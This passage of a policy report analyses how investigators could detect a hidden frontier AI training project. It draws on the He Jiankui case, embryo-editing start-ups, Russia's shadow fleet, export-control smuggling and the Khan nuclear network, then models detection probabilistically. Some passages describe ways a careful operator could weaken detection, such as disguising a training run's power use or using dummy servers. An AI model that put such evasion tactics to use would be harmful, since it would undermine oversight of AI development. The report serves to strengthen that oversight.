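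The registry entry was probably part of the same plan. Medical journals usually require researchers to register a clinical trial before they will publish the results, and He Jiankui had written a paper about the twins. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) reported that the paper was still unpublished a year later. He Jiankui might have announced the births in Hong Kong or waited, possibly for months, for a journal to accept the paper. Either way, Regalado exposed a secret that He meant to reveal, using a document He had put online himself.

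The He Jiankui case is weak evidence that outsiders would catch someone who wanted to stay hidden. If he had not sought credit, he would have had no reason to register his work. The summit organisers had heard rumours, and a whistleblower might eventually have come forward, but neither had exposed the work publicly by November 2018.

Exposure also came too late to prevent the births. A court later established that a third gene-edited baby had been born, according to Scientific American.

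### The scientists who knew

Cohen reports that Ferrell later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what He was doing. They included leading scientists in China and the United States, business executives, a fertility specialist and at least one Chinese politician, according to RNZ (2019). In April 2018 He emailed Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, to say that a woman was pregnant. Mello replied that he disapproved and did not want to be kept informed, but he remained an adviser until the news broke.

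Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, notes that researchers who had spoken to He Jiankui said they felt uneasy, and defended their silence partly by saying they had not been sure what he intended. Some had tried to talk him out of the plan. Telling a colleague in another country that his plan is a bad idea is much easier than reporting him, particularly when it is unclear who should receive the report.

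About a month before the summit, and weeks before Regalado's story, several of its organisers heard rumours that He was working on human embryos. The rumours helped persuade them to invite him to speak, according to Greely in *Book excerpt from CRISPR People*. An investigator who regularly spoke to people in the field might also have heard the rumours, but would not have learned from them that two babies were on the way.

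At the leak rate implied by the OpenAI disclosures, 60 people would produce about one public leak every eight years, so their silence is less surprising than it seems. A place to report concerns might raise that rate. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposed an international channel for such reports, and in 2021 the World Health Organization also recommended a confidential way to report such work. Someone who learned about a hidden AI project in 2026 would have much the same trouble finding a place to report it.

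### What followed He's exposure

On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He and two embryologists who had worked with him of illegal medical practice. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The embryologists received lesser sentences, according to *Human genome editing*, an article on preventing rogue experiments. The court found that the men had no medical qualifications and had knowingly broken regulations on assisted reproduction. Implanting edited embryos did not become a specific crime in China until a change to its criminal law took effect in March 2021.

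Prosecutors used a law on medical practice because no criminal law directly covered the alarming part of the experiment. Prosecutors of an AI project might likewise have to rely on customs or company law.

The speed of China's response depended on its government's attitude. Officials stopped He's work within four days of the first report because it embarrassed them in front of the world's leading gene-editing scientists. Mexico and Panama, by contrast, have allowed stem-cell clinics to operate in public for years. A government that had welcomed a multibillion-dollar data centre would lose much more by closing it than China lost by stopping one small team.

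### The embryo-editing companies of 2025 and 2026

American start-ups have since taken up embryo editing with private money. Since the mid-2010s, Congress has used its annual spending laws to bar the FDA from considering any trial in which a woman would become pregnant with an edited embryo. This makes such a pregnancy effectively illegal in the United States, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Companies can still edit embryos in a laboratory if they use private funding, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by Jewish World Review. A company could do its research lawfully at home and attempt a pregnancy in a country that allowed it.

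The best-documented example is Preventive, which the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington founded in San Francisco in 2025. That November, Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that the company had been quietly working toward the birth of an edited baby, with backing from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, his husband, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Long later said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that Preventive was considering doing its research in other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing was legal. The reporters could not establish how the arrangement would work or where the patients would come from.

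Executives privately said they had found an interested couple with a genetic disease, according to the Journal's sources. Harrington called this inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until research had shown the method to be safe. After the Journal's reporters approached the company, he announced Preventive and its $30 million in funding, about a week before their story appeared, according to Torre News' *'Tech titans' bidding to create designer baby*.

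Preventive had stayed quiet for about six months. The reporters relied on correspondence and on people who knew about private conversations. The company was secretive, but it isn't known to have broken a duty to disclose anything. Its case suggests that a venture with famous investors may find it harder to stay out of the news than a little-known scientist in Shenzhen. One case cannot settle this, because similar companies that stayed quiet would be unknown.

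Bootstrap Bio, another start-up, has been more open about its plans. It told investors that it planned to begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, according to the Bloomberg story. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* suggests the trials might be pregnancies with edited embryos, whereas Undark reports that the company's co-founder spoke in a podcast of trials on adults in Próspera. Editing an adult's ordinary cells, unlike editing an embryo, does not affect future generations.

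At a June 2025 conference in Berkeley, California, the biologist Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, raised the idea of implanting edited embryos in foreign countries. He thought a well-funded group could probably do it in 12 to 24 months. The organisers had asked the 100 or so participants not to identify speakers, but later put videos of some talks online, including Berry's. A month before the conference, three professional societies had estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade of research. This gap is a reason for regulators to watch such companies, though a public talk expresses interest and does not prove that anyone is carrying out the plan.

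Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, took the opposite approach. She told NPR (2025) that her company, then called Manhattan Project and later Manhattan Genomics, wanted to work "in the light". The company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which promised in its launch statement to operate only in the United States and under independent ethics oversight. In September it was testing its technology on cells in New York (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). None of these companies has announced a pregnancy.

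Three-person IVF, an older fertility technique, shows what could happen if a procedure restricted at home succeeds abroad. Doctors combine genetic material from two women's eggs, usually to stop a mother passing on certain diseases. The New York doctor John Zhang used it to help a couple have a boy in 2016, and transferred the embryo in Mexico because American rules prevented him from doing so in the US. The public learned of the birth about five months later, as his team prepared to present it at a medical conference. The FDA told Zhang in 2017 to stop marketing the technique. By November 2026, clinics in countries without rules against it were routinely selling it to foreign patients, according to an investigation by the health news outlet STAT.

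### How well the comparison fits an AI project

| | Stem-cell clinics | He's experiment | Preventive | Example project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or customers | A steady supply of paying patients | Eight couples | At least one couple, if it attempted a pregnancy | None needed for training |
| Publicity | Constant advertising | Planned for the end | Little until reporters called | None needed for training |
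| Physical size | Ordinary medical offices | A laboratory and a fertility clinic | A start-up's laboratory | A data centre with a 167 MW supply |
| Money | Median price of $4,000 per treatment | About $40,000 offered to each couple, plus research costs | $30 million raised | About $5 billion over two years |
| People who knew | Anyone who saw an advertisement | His team, the couples and about 60 others | Unknown; included investors and staff | 150 to 300 technical staff, plus backers and suppliers |

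The clinics were so easy to find mainly because they had customers, but an AI project could train a model without any. If its backers later sold access, buyers would want to know who had made the model and how it compared with others. That would expose the project only after the model existed. Turner's searches would quickly find a commercial AI service, but not the work that led up to it.

Publicity is harder to judge because it depends on what the backers want. He Jiankui wanted scientific recognition, so he had to reveal what he had done. Zhang also had a result to present to colleagues. An AI founder who wanted the same recognition would have to publish results or release a model. Someone who wanted to use a powerful model privately, perhaps for trading or research, would have no such reason to go public. The medical cases are poor evidence about such people, because anyone who never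 sought attention was less likely to become known.

Even a founder who did seek recognition might wait until training was finished. If the example project took 20 months to build its data centre, as Google did with its third Omaha building, and then nine and a half months to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, it would finish after about 29 months, which is also how long He Jiankui's work stayed secret. A government that learned of the project then could restrict the model's use but not prevent its creation. Because a model is easier to copy than an embryo is to edit, the government would also need to find out who else already had the weights.

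An AI project would be easier to find than this comparison suggests because it would be physically larger. He Jiankui needed microscopes, embryos and CRISPR materials that many laboratories buy, and his building would not have looked unusual from the outside. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the newest gene-editing tools, forbids its licensees to edit embryos for pregnancy, but the materials are too cheap and common for it to track them all. The example project's chip order and power supply, by contrast, would leave evidence that an investigator could find without an insider's help.

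A frontier AI project would also cost far more, so many more outsiders would hold records of its spending. The payments He offered to eight couples would have totaled about $320,000 if all of them had received the full amount, which a small company could pay without attracting attention. Preventive's $30 million is about a hundred times that, and the example project's budget is about 170 times Preventive's. A single backer could, however, avoid the fundraising that put Bootstrap Bio's plans in front of a reporter.

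The number of insiders helps detection less than the table suggests. More people would have direct knowledge of the example project than of He's work, and they would have it for years. But many people who heard about He's plans knew that scientists at a 2015 international summit had called such work irresponsible, and most still did not report him. An engineer training a model in a country without an AI law might see nothing to report. He's critics could also recognise the offence from one sentence about a pregnancy, while an outsider who heard that a start-up was training a large model abroad could not tell from that alone whether the project was hidden or merely secretive.

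## What sanctions evasion and the Khan nuclear network show

He Jiankui's experiment needed almost nothing that customs officers could have stopped. The example project would have to import billions of dollars' worth of equipment into its host country, so it is more like the illicit trades in oil, electronics and nuclear equipment. Governments have long experience of finding such trades but have been less successful at ending them.

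### The tankers that carry sanctioned oil

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the EU and Australia barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude oil sold above a set price, at first $60 a barrel. Russian exporters turned to a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers whose owners, managers and insurers are outside those countries, so the cap does not bind them. Western governments responded by blacklisting individual ships. The EU bars listed tankers from EU ports and from receiving services there.

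Analysts identify these ships by comparing several kinds of record:

- **Position signals.** Large ships must broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio. A tanker that goes silent near a Russian port and reappears sitting lower in the water has probably loaded oil.
- **Satellite images.** Radar satellites can see ships at night and through cloud, so they can show a tanker that is not broadcasting or whose signal gives a false position.
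- **Insurance.** A group of mutual insurers, known as clubs, covers most of the world's tankers against oil spills. Analysts look for ships that the clubs do not cover.
- **Ownership.** Every large ship has a permanent number that stays the same when its name, owner or flag changes, so analysts can follow it from one shell company to the next.

*Shadow fleet tracker* (2026), from the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, draws on ownership records in the ship database Equasis, voyages tracked by the data company Kpler, and data from the insurers' clubs. A gap in position signals is weak evidence by itself, because radio jamming and poor reception also cause gaps. It is much stronger evidence if the ship also has an unknown owner and no recognised insurer.

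In October 2026, 184 shadow tankers carried 3.6 million barrels of Russian oil a day, two-thirds of the country's seaborne oil exports, according to KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026). Other counts are higher, partly because they include ships that did not carry Russian oil that month. *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, puts the fleet at over 700 tankers. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service counted more than 1,100 in December 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine tracks 1100+ tankers in Russia's shadow fleet*. A list published by Ukrainian military intelligence, War & Sanctions' *Marine vessels*, names 1,488 ships of various kinds and 545 of their captains.

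KSE Institute published its October figures on 2 December, so the detection lag for the shadow fleet's shipments is about a month. The lag is short because every cargo starts at one of a few known Russian ports and the same ships keep coming back. Analysts know less about the buyers. The destination was unknown for 47% of the October shipments.

### What blacklisting the ships achieved

FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Refineries, Shadow Fleet* (2026) reports that the EU had listed more than 690 shadow vessels by November 2026. Many of those vessels still sail, and FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) reports that sanctioned shadow tankers carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude in September. KSE Institute found that 41 tankers had carried Russian oil under Equatorial Guinea's flag since December 2025, 40 of them sanctioned by at least one government. The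 institute's growth rates imply that the shadow fleet's share of Russia's seaborne exports rose from about 58% to 67% in the year to October 2026.

Blacklisting has made the Russian oil trade more expensive. Ukrainian intelligence figures in the Odessa Journal suggest that sanctions drove more than 20% of tankers out of the trade, though Russia brought in over 40 others in 2025. Charter and insurance costs rose, and buyers demanded large discounts. Russia's oil and gas revenue fell by 24% that year, partly because world oil prices were lower. Ukraine is a party to the war, so its figures may be biased. When oil prices rose after March 2026, Russia's finances improved for a time, according to PISM.

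Exposure also changed who protects the ships. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, explains that Russia had benefited from keeping its distance from the fleet. As foreign ship registers turned the tankers away and detentions made false flags riskier, Russia moved them onto its own register. The shipping-data company Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 86 such transfers between the start of July and early October, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). European states now board and inspect tankers in the Danish straits and the English Channel, and Russian warships have begun to escort them. Russia can no longer deny its involvement, but a European navy that boards one of these ships now risks a confrontation with a nuclear power.

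The EU has since targeted the people behind the ships. On 16 November it sanctioned 12 individuals and 101 entities, including buyers of Russian oil products in the United Arab Emirates, China, Seychelles and Oman, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Energy Revenues* (2026). It is too early to measure the effect.

### Two front companies in Brooklyn

Companies that buy controlled electronics for Russia deal in much smaller shipments. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States greatly extended its export controls on components with both civilian and military uses. Nikolay Goltsev, of Montreal, and Salimdzhon Nasriddinov, of Brooklyn, bought such components from American manufacturers through two Brooklyn companies, SH Brothers and SN Electronics. They sent goods worth more than $7 million to intermediaries in Turkey, Hong Kong, India, China and the United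 Arab Emirates, which rerouted them to Russia, according to WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls. An official quoted by the US Department of Justice put the number of shipments at over 300, so the average shipment was worth about $23,000.

Some of the components that SH Brothers shipped were later found in Russian weapons, according to the export-control newsletter WTTL. Manufacturers can often trace such parts to their first buyer, as Gigabyte did with the server found in Shanghai. It is unclear whether the parts found in the weapons first led investigators to the two companies.

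Agents arrested Nasriddinov on 31 October 2023, about 20 months after the new controls began, so detecting the breaches of those controls took at most 20 months. He, Goltsev and a third defendant pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced Goltsev to 40 months in prison.

Captured weapons are unusually good evidence because investigators can examine the parts inside them. Chips in a hidden data centre would stay there, so investigators would have to start from the sale.

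### How the Khan network operated

The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan is the closest match to a hidden private AI project. In the 1970s, Khan worked in the Netherlands for a company involved in enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the rare form that can fuel a bomb. He took designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders used for enrichment, back to Pakistan, where he ran the country's enrichment programme and bought equipment through a network of European suppliers. From the late 1980s, he used his contacts to sell the technology to other countries.

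The Khan network's sales evaded Western nuclear export controls and helped Iran and Libya break their commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, says the network began under state control and became a largely private criminal enterprise that dealt with at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen. He describes the sales to Libya as almost exclusively private transactions. But Pakistan's government knew what Khan was doing and ignored it because its own bomb programme depended on him, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*.

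| Date | What the network did | What foreign governments knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Sold centrifuge designs and samples to Iran | US agencies began to collect evidence around 1988 |
| 1990 | Offered Iraq bomb designs and help with enrichment | International inspectors obtained Iraqi memos about the offer in 1995 |
| 1994–95 | Sent Iran two containers of used centrifuges for about $3 million in cash | American agencies were still debating Khan's role in Iran |
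| 1997 | Made its first major sale to Libya | British intelligence suspected Libya was a customer by April 2000 |
| 2001–02 | Set up production in Malaysia and gave Libya designs for a nuclear weapon | British intelligence knew of the Malaysian production by March 2002 |
| December 2002 – August 2003 | Sent four shipments of parts from Malaysia to Dubai | The CIA tracked parts from the factory |

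The Libyan order was by far the largest. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that Libya wanted 10,000 advanced centrifuges. Each had about 100 components, so the network had to make or buy about a million parts.

Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) made centrifuge parts for Khan's network at a factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia, with about 30 permanent staff. According to a public report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, placed an order worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million) and presented it as work for the oil and gas industry. Tahir also sent the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner to advise on production. Tinner took back each drawing once a part was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computers. He said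 he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff believed him.

When police showed Malaysia's nuclear experts photographs of the factory's parts, the experts could not confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge, because similar parts have many industrial uses. The raw material was ordinary aluminium that needed no licence. Only someone who already knew about the network could have recognised what the factory was making.

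### The seizure on the *BBC China*

According to a New York Times account on the website of the television series Frontline World, the CIA had penetrated the factory, and spy satellites followed a shipment to Dubai, where someone relabelled the goods "used machinery" and loaded them onto the German-owned ship *BBC China*. On 4 October 2003 the ship, bound for Libya, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy, where American and Italian officials removed five containers. According to one account cited in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), they gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload.

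The seized parts on the Malaysian police list total about 25,000, or 2.5% of the million that the Libyan order required. The list may be incomplete, since James Lawler, who led the CIA's work against the network, later spoke of hundreds of thousands. Other deliveries continued. Tahir told the police that equipment from a Turkish supplier on the same ship went on to Libya, and that he sent another consignment there two weeks later without obstruction.

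The seizure mattered mainly because, as RUSI explains, it let American and British officials show how much they knew without revealing their sources. Libya publicly gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes in December 2003. Pakistan resisted acting against Khan until early 2004, when Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told President Pervez Musharraf that Washington was about to go public. Khan was soon in custody, and in February he confessed on television.

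### The informants

Urs Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich, all engineers, supplied the Khan network and then worked for the CIA against it. Albright and Rietz attended the family's 2012 trial in Switzerland and describe it in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*. Friedrich Tinner said the family had signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company on 18 June 2003. Media reports had dated Urs's cooperation to 2000 or 2001.

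If the later date is right, the Tinners were not the agencies' first source. British intelligence knew of Khan's production facilities in Malaysia 15 months before the contract, and a month before Urs became a full-time consultant at SCOPE. The agencies had other sources. A former CIA official told Time, in *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*, that the agencies had been inside Khan's residence and facilities. Lawler's team also set up front companies that sold compromised equipment to illicit nuclear programmes, according to ETV Bharat's *Ex-CIA Officer Says Pakistani Generals Were On AQ Khan's Payroll* (2025). No more than ten officers at CIA headquarters worked exclusively on the operation.

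The Swiss judges thought the Tinners had cooperated mainly for money and out of fear of the consequences of refusing. Tahir had paid the family 22.5 million Swiss francs but was behind on his payments when they changed sides. The agencies could recruit them because they were businessmen with a financial stake in the network and little loyalty to its aims. The CIA also paid them directly, whereas existing reward schemes would pay an employee of a hidden AI project only after a fine or confiscation.

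### Did the agencies wait too long?

Khan might have been stopped before he sold anything. In 1975 Dutch authorities considered arresting him, and the CIA told them "Let him go; we'll watch him", according to the journalist Douglas Frantz in Ideastream Public Media's *The 'Fallout' Of The CIA's Race To Get Khan* (2011). Frantz argues that the CIA could have stopped Khan in the 1970s but was obsessed with gathering information. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, also claimed that the agency intervened to block court action, according to The Washington Times (2006).

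Arresting Khan in 1975 might have delayed Pakistan's bomb, but the CIA could not have known then that he would later sell to others. Lawler says his colleagues did not imagine it even after years of watching Khan supply Pakistan. "We were very slow," he said in 2025, blaming limited resources and competing crises such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The delay in the 1990s seems to have come mostly from disagreement. *Khan?*, a blog post by the security think tank BASIC, quotes a 2007 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs that US government departments agreed only in about 1999, after about ten years of analysing and debating the evidence, that Khan was personally helping Iran's enrichment programme. The detection lag for the Iranian sales was therefore about 12 years, although a few analysts presumably suspected Khan much earlier. Diplomacy added to the delay. According to Albright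 and Hinderstein, Washington challenged Pakistan about Khan but would not or could not supply enough evidence to change Pakistan's position.

From 2000, British and American officials deliberately put off closing the network so that they could learn its full extent. The detailed knowledge they gained helped persuade Libya to disarm. But Libya says it received the weapon designs in late 2001 or early 2002, more than a year after British intelligence had begun to suspect that it was a customer. In July 2002 British officials still described such a transfer as something they feared, so they were probably unaware that it had happened. Watching a secret supplier is safe only if the agencies involved can see every important delivery, which the British and Americans could not do.

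The same choice would be harder with an AI project. An intelligence service might want to learn who was funding it and where else it had chips. But if the example project finished its training run in the meantime, seizing the cluster might not be enough, because copies of the model could be elsewhere.

### What happened to the network's members

Few of Khan's associates spent long in prison. Fitzpatrick reported in 2007 that only a few of about 40 publicly identified members of the network were in prison. Pakistan pardoned Khan and kept him under house arrest for five years. Malaysia held Tahir for four years without charge. A German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch, who supplied equipment for the Libyan plant, to five and a half years, but he served two. The two Tinner brothers were sentenced to the time they had already spent in detention. Under American pressure, the Swiss government had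 secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence in their case, and prosecutors had to rebuild it from copies.

Nobody prosecuted SCOPE's directors. The Malaysian police concluded that the company had been misled and had broken no law, because Malaysia did not control the parts SCOPE made. The police had started investigating only after CIA and MI6 officers brought them information in November 2003.

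### Where the trades were vulnerable

Each of these businesses had to keep trading, which gave investigators many chances to notice it. Suppose each shipment has a 1% chance of exposing an illicit trade, independently of the others. After 300 shipments, as in the Brooklyn case, the chance that at least one has exposed it is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. A business that stopped after one purchase would face a 1% risk. The calculation is crude because investigators notice some shipments much more easily than others, and one exposure often leads them to past shipments. But it explains why small dealers who trade for years are often caught.

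Repeated dealings also create people who can be recruited as informants. Khan needed people to buy the machines, run the factory and ship the parts. Investigators could put pressure on them through their bank accounts, unpaid invoices and the courts in their home countries. SCOPE's factory workers were less useful as informants because they didn't know they were making centrifuge parts. The shadow fleet's owners, managers and insurers are vulnerable to the same kinds of pressure as Khan's associates, and the EU is now sanctioning them by name.

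The businesses lasted because a government tolerated or protected them, or had no law against what they did. Pakistan protected Khan, and Russia protects its tankers. Malaysia did not knowingly shelter SCOPE, but it had no rule that covered the factory's work and no reason to look until other countries supplied evidence. Its trade minister gave a similar explanation in November 2026 for not investigating Megaspeed's local subsidiary. Outside pressure can change how governments act, as it did with several ship registers and with Pakistan when it faced public exposure. Russia is much harder to pressure because oil sales fund its war.

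How quickly an illicit trade is stopped once it is found depends largely on the host country's attitude. The Brooklyn companies were within reach of American police, so their business ended with the arrests. It took three and a half years to interrupt the Libyan deal after British intelligence first suspected it. The shadow fleet is still operating, though its voyages have been public knowledge for almost four years. A hidden AI project in a welcoming country would be more like the last two cases.

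### One purchase instead of hundreds

The example project might need only one large purchase of chips. Once its 39,500 GB200s were running, analysts would have no regular cargo to track and no customers to question. At the pace alleged in the Supermicro case, $510 million of servers in two months, the project's $3.1 billion of equipment would arrive in about a year. The Libyan deal ran for six years, and at the end Libya still lacked essential parts, such as the centrifuges' spinning tubes. AI servers leave the factory complete and ready to install, so even a partial order would give the project a smaller working cluster.

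Detection as slow as in the Khan case would come too late for an AI project. About three years passed between the first major sale to Libya and the first British suspicion that Libya was a customer, while the example project could finish training in 29 months. Even the 20 months that the Brooklyn case may have lasted would be enough time to finish construction.

A single purchase would also give an intelligence service less time to act. Lawler's front companies could sell faulty equipment because the programmes they targeted kept buying. The Tinners changed sides after many years in the business. An agency that learned of the example project's order halfway through delivery would have only months to find a source, and most of the people involved would work for large, lawful companies.

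The size of the order makes the project easier to detect. Libya's deal cost $100 million by the CIA's estimate or $200 million by the Libyans' account, and the network spread it over dozens of suppliers. The example project would spend at least 15 times as much on equipment that only a few companies make. Those companies know what an AI server is, whereas Malaysia's nuclear experts could not identify a centrifuge part from a photograph. If the seller reported the order or a government asked about it, investigators would not need 300 chances. But when the purchase is legal, the seller has no duty to report it, and whether anyone asks depends on whether a government is already looking.

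The project would still depend on outsiders after buying its chips. It would need software updates and replacements for failed chips, and it would have to pay for electricity every month. A chip maker that learned who its customer was could withdraw support, much as Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed. If the project tried to keep up with the leading labs, it would have to buy more chips every year.

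## Combining the signs into a judgement

Almost every sign of a hidden project also fits some lawful business. Investigators can still reach a confident judgement by combining weak signs if the signs are independent and the investigators know roughly how often each one appears at lawful sites.

### From a list of sites to a probability

Suppose an investigator has a list of 2,000 sites large enough for the example project and knows that it is at one of them. The base rate, meaning the share of candidate sites that hold a hidden project, is 1 in 2,000, so the odds for any particular site are 1 to 1,999.

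Each sign multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if there is a hidden project than if there is none. A sign that 75% of hidden projects and 15% of other sites would show has a ratio of 5. This is Bayes' theorem in its simplest form:

posterior odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio × …

All the figures in the table are invented to show the method.

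| Sign at one site | Hidden projects that show it | Other sites that show it | Likelihood ratio | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.05% |
| Owners concealed behind foreign companies | 75% | 15% | 5 | 0.25% |
| A supplier's record of a large chip delivery to a firm with no known customers | 60% | 6% | 10 | 2.4% |
| A former employee's account of an undeclared training run | 20% | 1% | 20 | 33% |
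| Several senior researchers who moved nearby and name no employer | 25% | 5% | 5 | 71% |

The four ratios multiply to 5,000, which makes the odds 5,000 to 1,999, or a probability of about 71%. Without the former employee's account, the probability falls to 11%. If investigators had questioned former staff and none had reported a training run, it would fall to 9%, because that result is a little more common at lawful sites.

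Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each sign adds new information. If the report of the chip delivery came from the same former employee instead of the supplier, it would only repeat the employee's account, and the probability would be 20%. Investigators can easily count the same information twice when two newspapers quote the same official, or when an analyst interprets a satellite image after hearing a rumour about the site.

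A site with concealed owners, a large chip delivery and relocated researchers has only an 11% chance of being the hidden project, because about one of the 1,999 lawful sites would show all three signs by coincidence and the hidden project would show them only about 11% of the time. The hidden project would show all four signs about 2% of the time, so an authority that waited for all four, as in the table, would miss nearly every such project.

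The result depends heavily on the base rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. With a list of 500 sites, a site showing the four signs would have a 91% chance of being the hidden project. With 10,000 sites, the chance would be 33%. The example also assumes that a hidden project exists. If there were a 10% chance that the list of 2,000 sites included one, the chance for a site showing the four signs would be 20%. Nobody has publicly identified a hidden project, so an investigator should not start out certain that one exists.

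### Common false alarms

Stealth start-ups show many of the same signs as hidden projects in their ownership, recruitment and payments. However, few stay nameless for long, and a lawful one should answer a regulator truthfully.

Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI data centres from outside, but bitcoin miners use specialised processors that cannot train AI models. Suppliers' delivery records would therefore usually distinguish the two. Some mining companies have moved into AI, so a site's past use for mining does not rule out AI training there now.

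Government computing centres are harder to rule out because officials may lawfully refuse to say who uses them. Another government department or an allied intelligence service might be able to confirm that a site belongs to the state, but a journalist usually cannot. An outsider would struggle to tell a classified site from a private project under state protection.

Ruling out lawful sites is as useful as finding new signs. If investigators could rule out 1,500 of the 2,000 sites by identifying their users, the three signs that gave an 11% chance of a hidden project would give a 33% chance at one of the remaining 500. Investigators would need to know who uses each site, not just who owns it, since a hidden project could rent from a well-known company.

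### The chance that a search finds a project

Suppose, again with invented figures, that over a project's lifetime chip records have a 30% chance of exposing it, images and electricity records 40%, evidence from staff 25%, and financial records 20%. The chance that all four methods fail is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8, or about 25%, so the search as a whole has about a 75% chance of finding the project.

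That calculation assumes that the methods fail independently. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellite images and power monitoring do fail independently, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. But a host government friendly to the project could withhold electricity records, bank reports and permission for inspections all at once, and a careful owner could weaken several methods together.

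Suppose half of hidden projects are careful, and each method's chance of finding a careful one is a fifth of its average chance. To keep the average the same, its chance of finding a careless one must be 1.8 times the average. The search then finds 95% of careless projects and 21% of careful ones, or 58% overall. About four in five of the projects it finds are careless, so an authority that learned only from the projects it found would underestimate those it missed.

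Nuclear safeguards offer a benchmark. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency's modelling standards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. To raise their chance of finding a hidden project from 75% to 90%, investigators would need a fifth independent method with a 60% chance of success. The agency also has an advantage over them, because governments declare their nuclear material and admit its inspectors.

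How high the chance must be to deter a project depends on what its backers stand to gain and lose. Parshall uses a result from the theory of inspections, in which a rational violator is deterred only if

chance of being caught > gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

If a backer expects success to be worth $10 billion and would lose a $4.5 billion cluster if caught, deterrence takes a detection chance above 69%. If success were worth $50 billion, it would take 92%. These thresholds hold only if being caught leads to the loss of the cluster, which a welcoming host might prevent.

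### Choosing which sites to inspect

Random inspections are a poor way to find a single site, because inspectors would have to visit 1,900 of the 2,000 sites for a 95% chance of reaching it. Visiting only sites with both concealed owners and a large chip delivery would mean checking about 18 lawful sites for a 45% chance of finding the project. The same number of random visits would give about a 1% chance.

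Random inspections work better against a project spread over many sites, because finding one is enough. Parshall calculates that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, if a run of 10^26 FLOP used about 130 small American sites and 235,000 premises could house one. Raising the chance to 99% would take about 1.4 times as many inspections. By comparison, the US workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

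Parshall's main estimate assumes that an inspector always recognises a hidden cluster on arrival. The dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case give reason to doubt this. The plan also needs a government with the power to enter thousands of premises, and an outside investigator would not have that power in the host country.

Weak evidence from a suspect site can accumulate over time. An operator who tries to disguise a training run from the power detector designed by Kimpson and colleagues can reduce its detection rate to only a few times its 1% false-alarm rate. But the detector examines 288 five-minute periods a day. At a 4% detection rate, it would flag a training run 11 or 12 times a day, compared with about three false alarms a day at a site that was not training. If the periods were independent, a site without training would reach 11 flags on about one day in 5,000.

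In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, a rule that counted flagged periods over a day raised false alarms in only two of 2,000 runs without training. The rule would not remove persistent false alarms caused by other machinery, so inspectors would still have to rule out such machinery at the site.

### How long detection took in earlier cases

Two of the earlier cases show how long investigators took to make their findings public. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the American network accused of smuggling $160 million of Nvidia chips operated from October 2024 to May 2025, and that prosecutors unsealed the indictment in December 2025. C4ADS (2026) published its findings in September 2026 on chips that Chinese universities had bought since July 2025.

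In the table, the lag ends at the first known official suspicion or public report. Where neither date is known, it ends at the arrests or charges, so the figure is an upper limit.

| Case | First known sign | Who found it | Detection lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stem-cell clinics | Advertisements | The bioethicist Leigh Turner | Days, for some new clinics | Most stayed open |
| Russia's shadow fleet | Ship positions, ownership and insurance records | KSE Institute and other analysts | About a month | Many blacklisted ships still sail |
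| Preventive, embryo editing | Correspondence and people who knew | Wall Street Journal reporters | About 6 months | The company announced itself |
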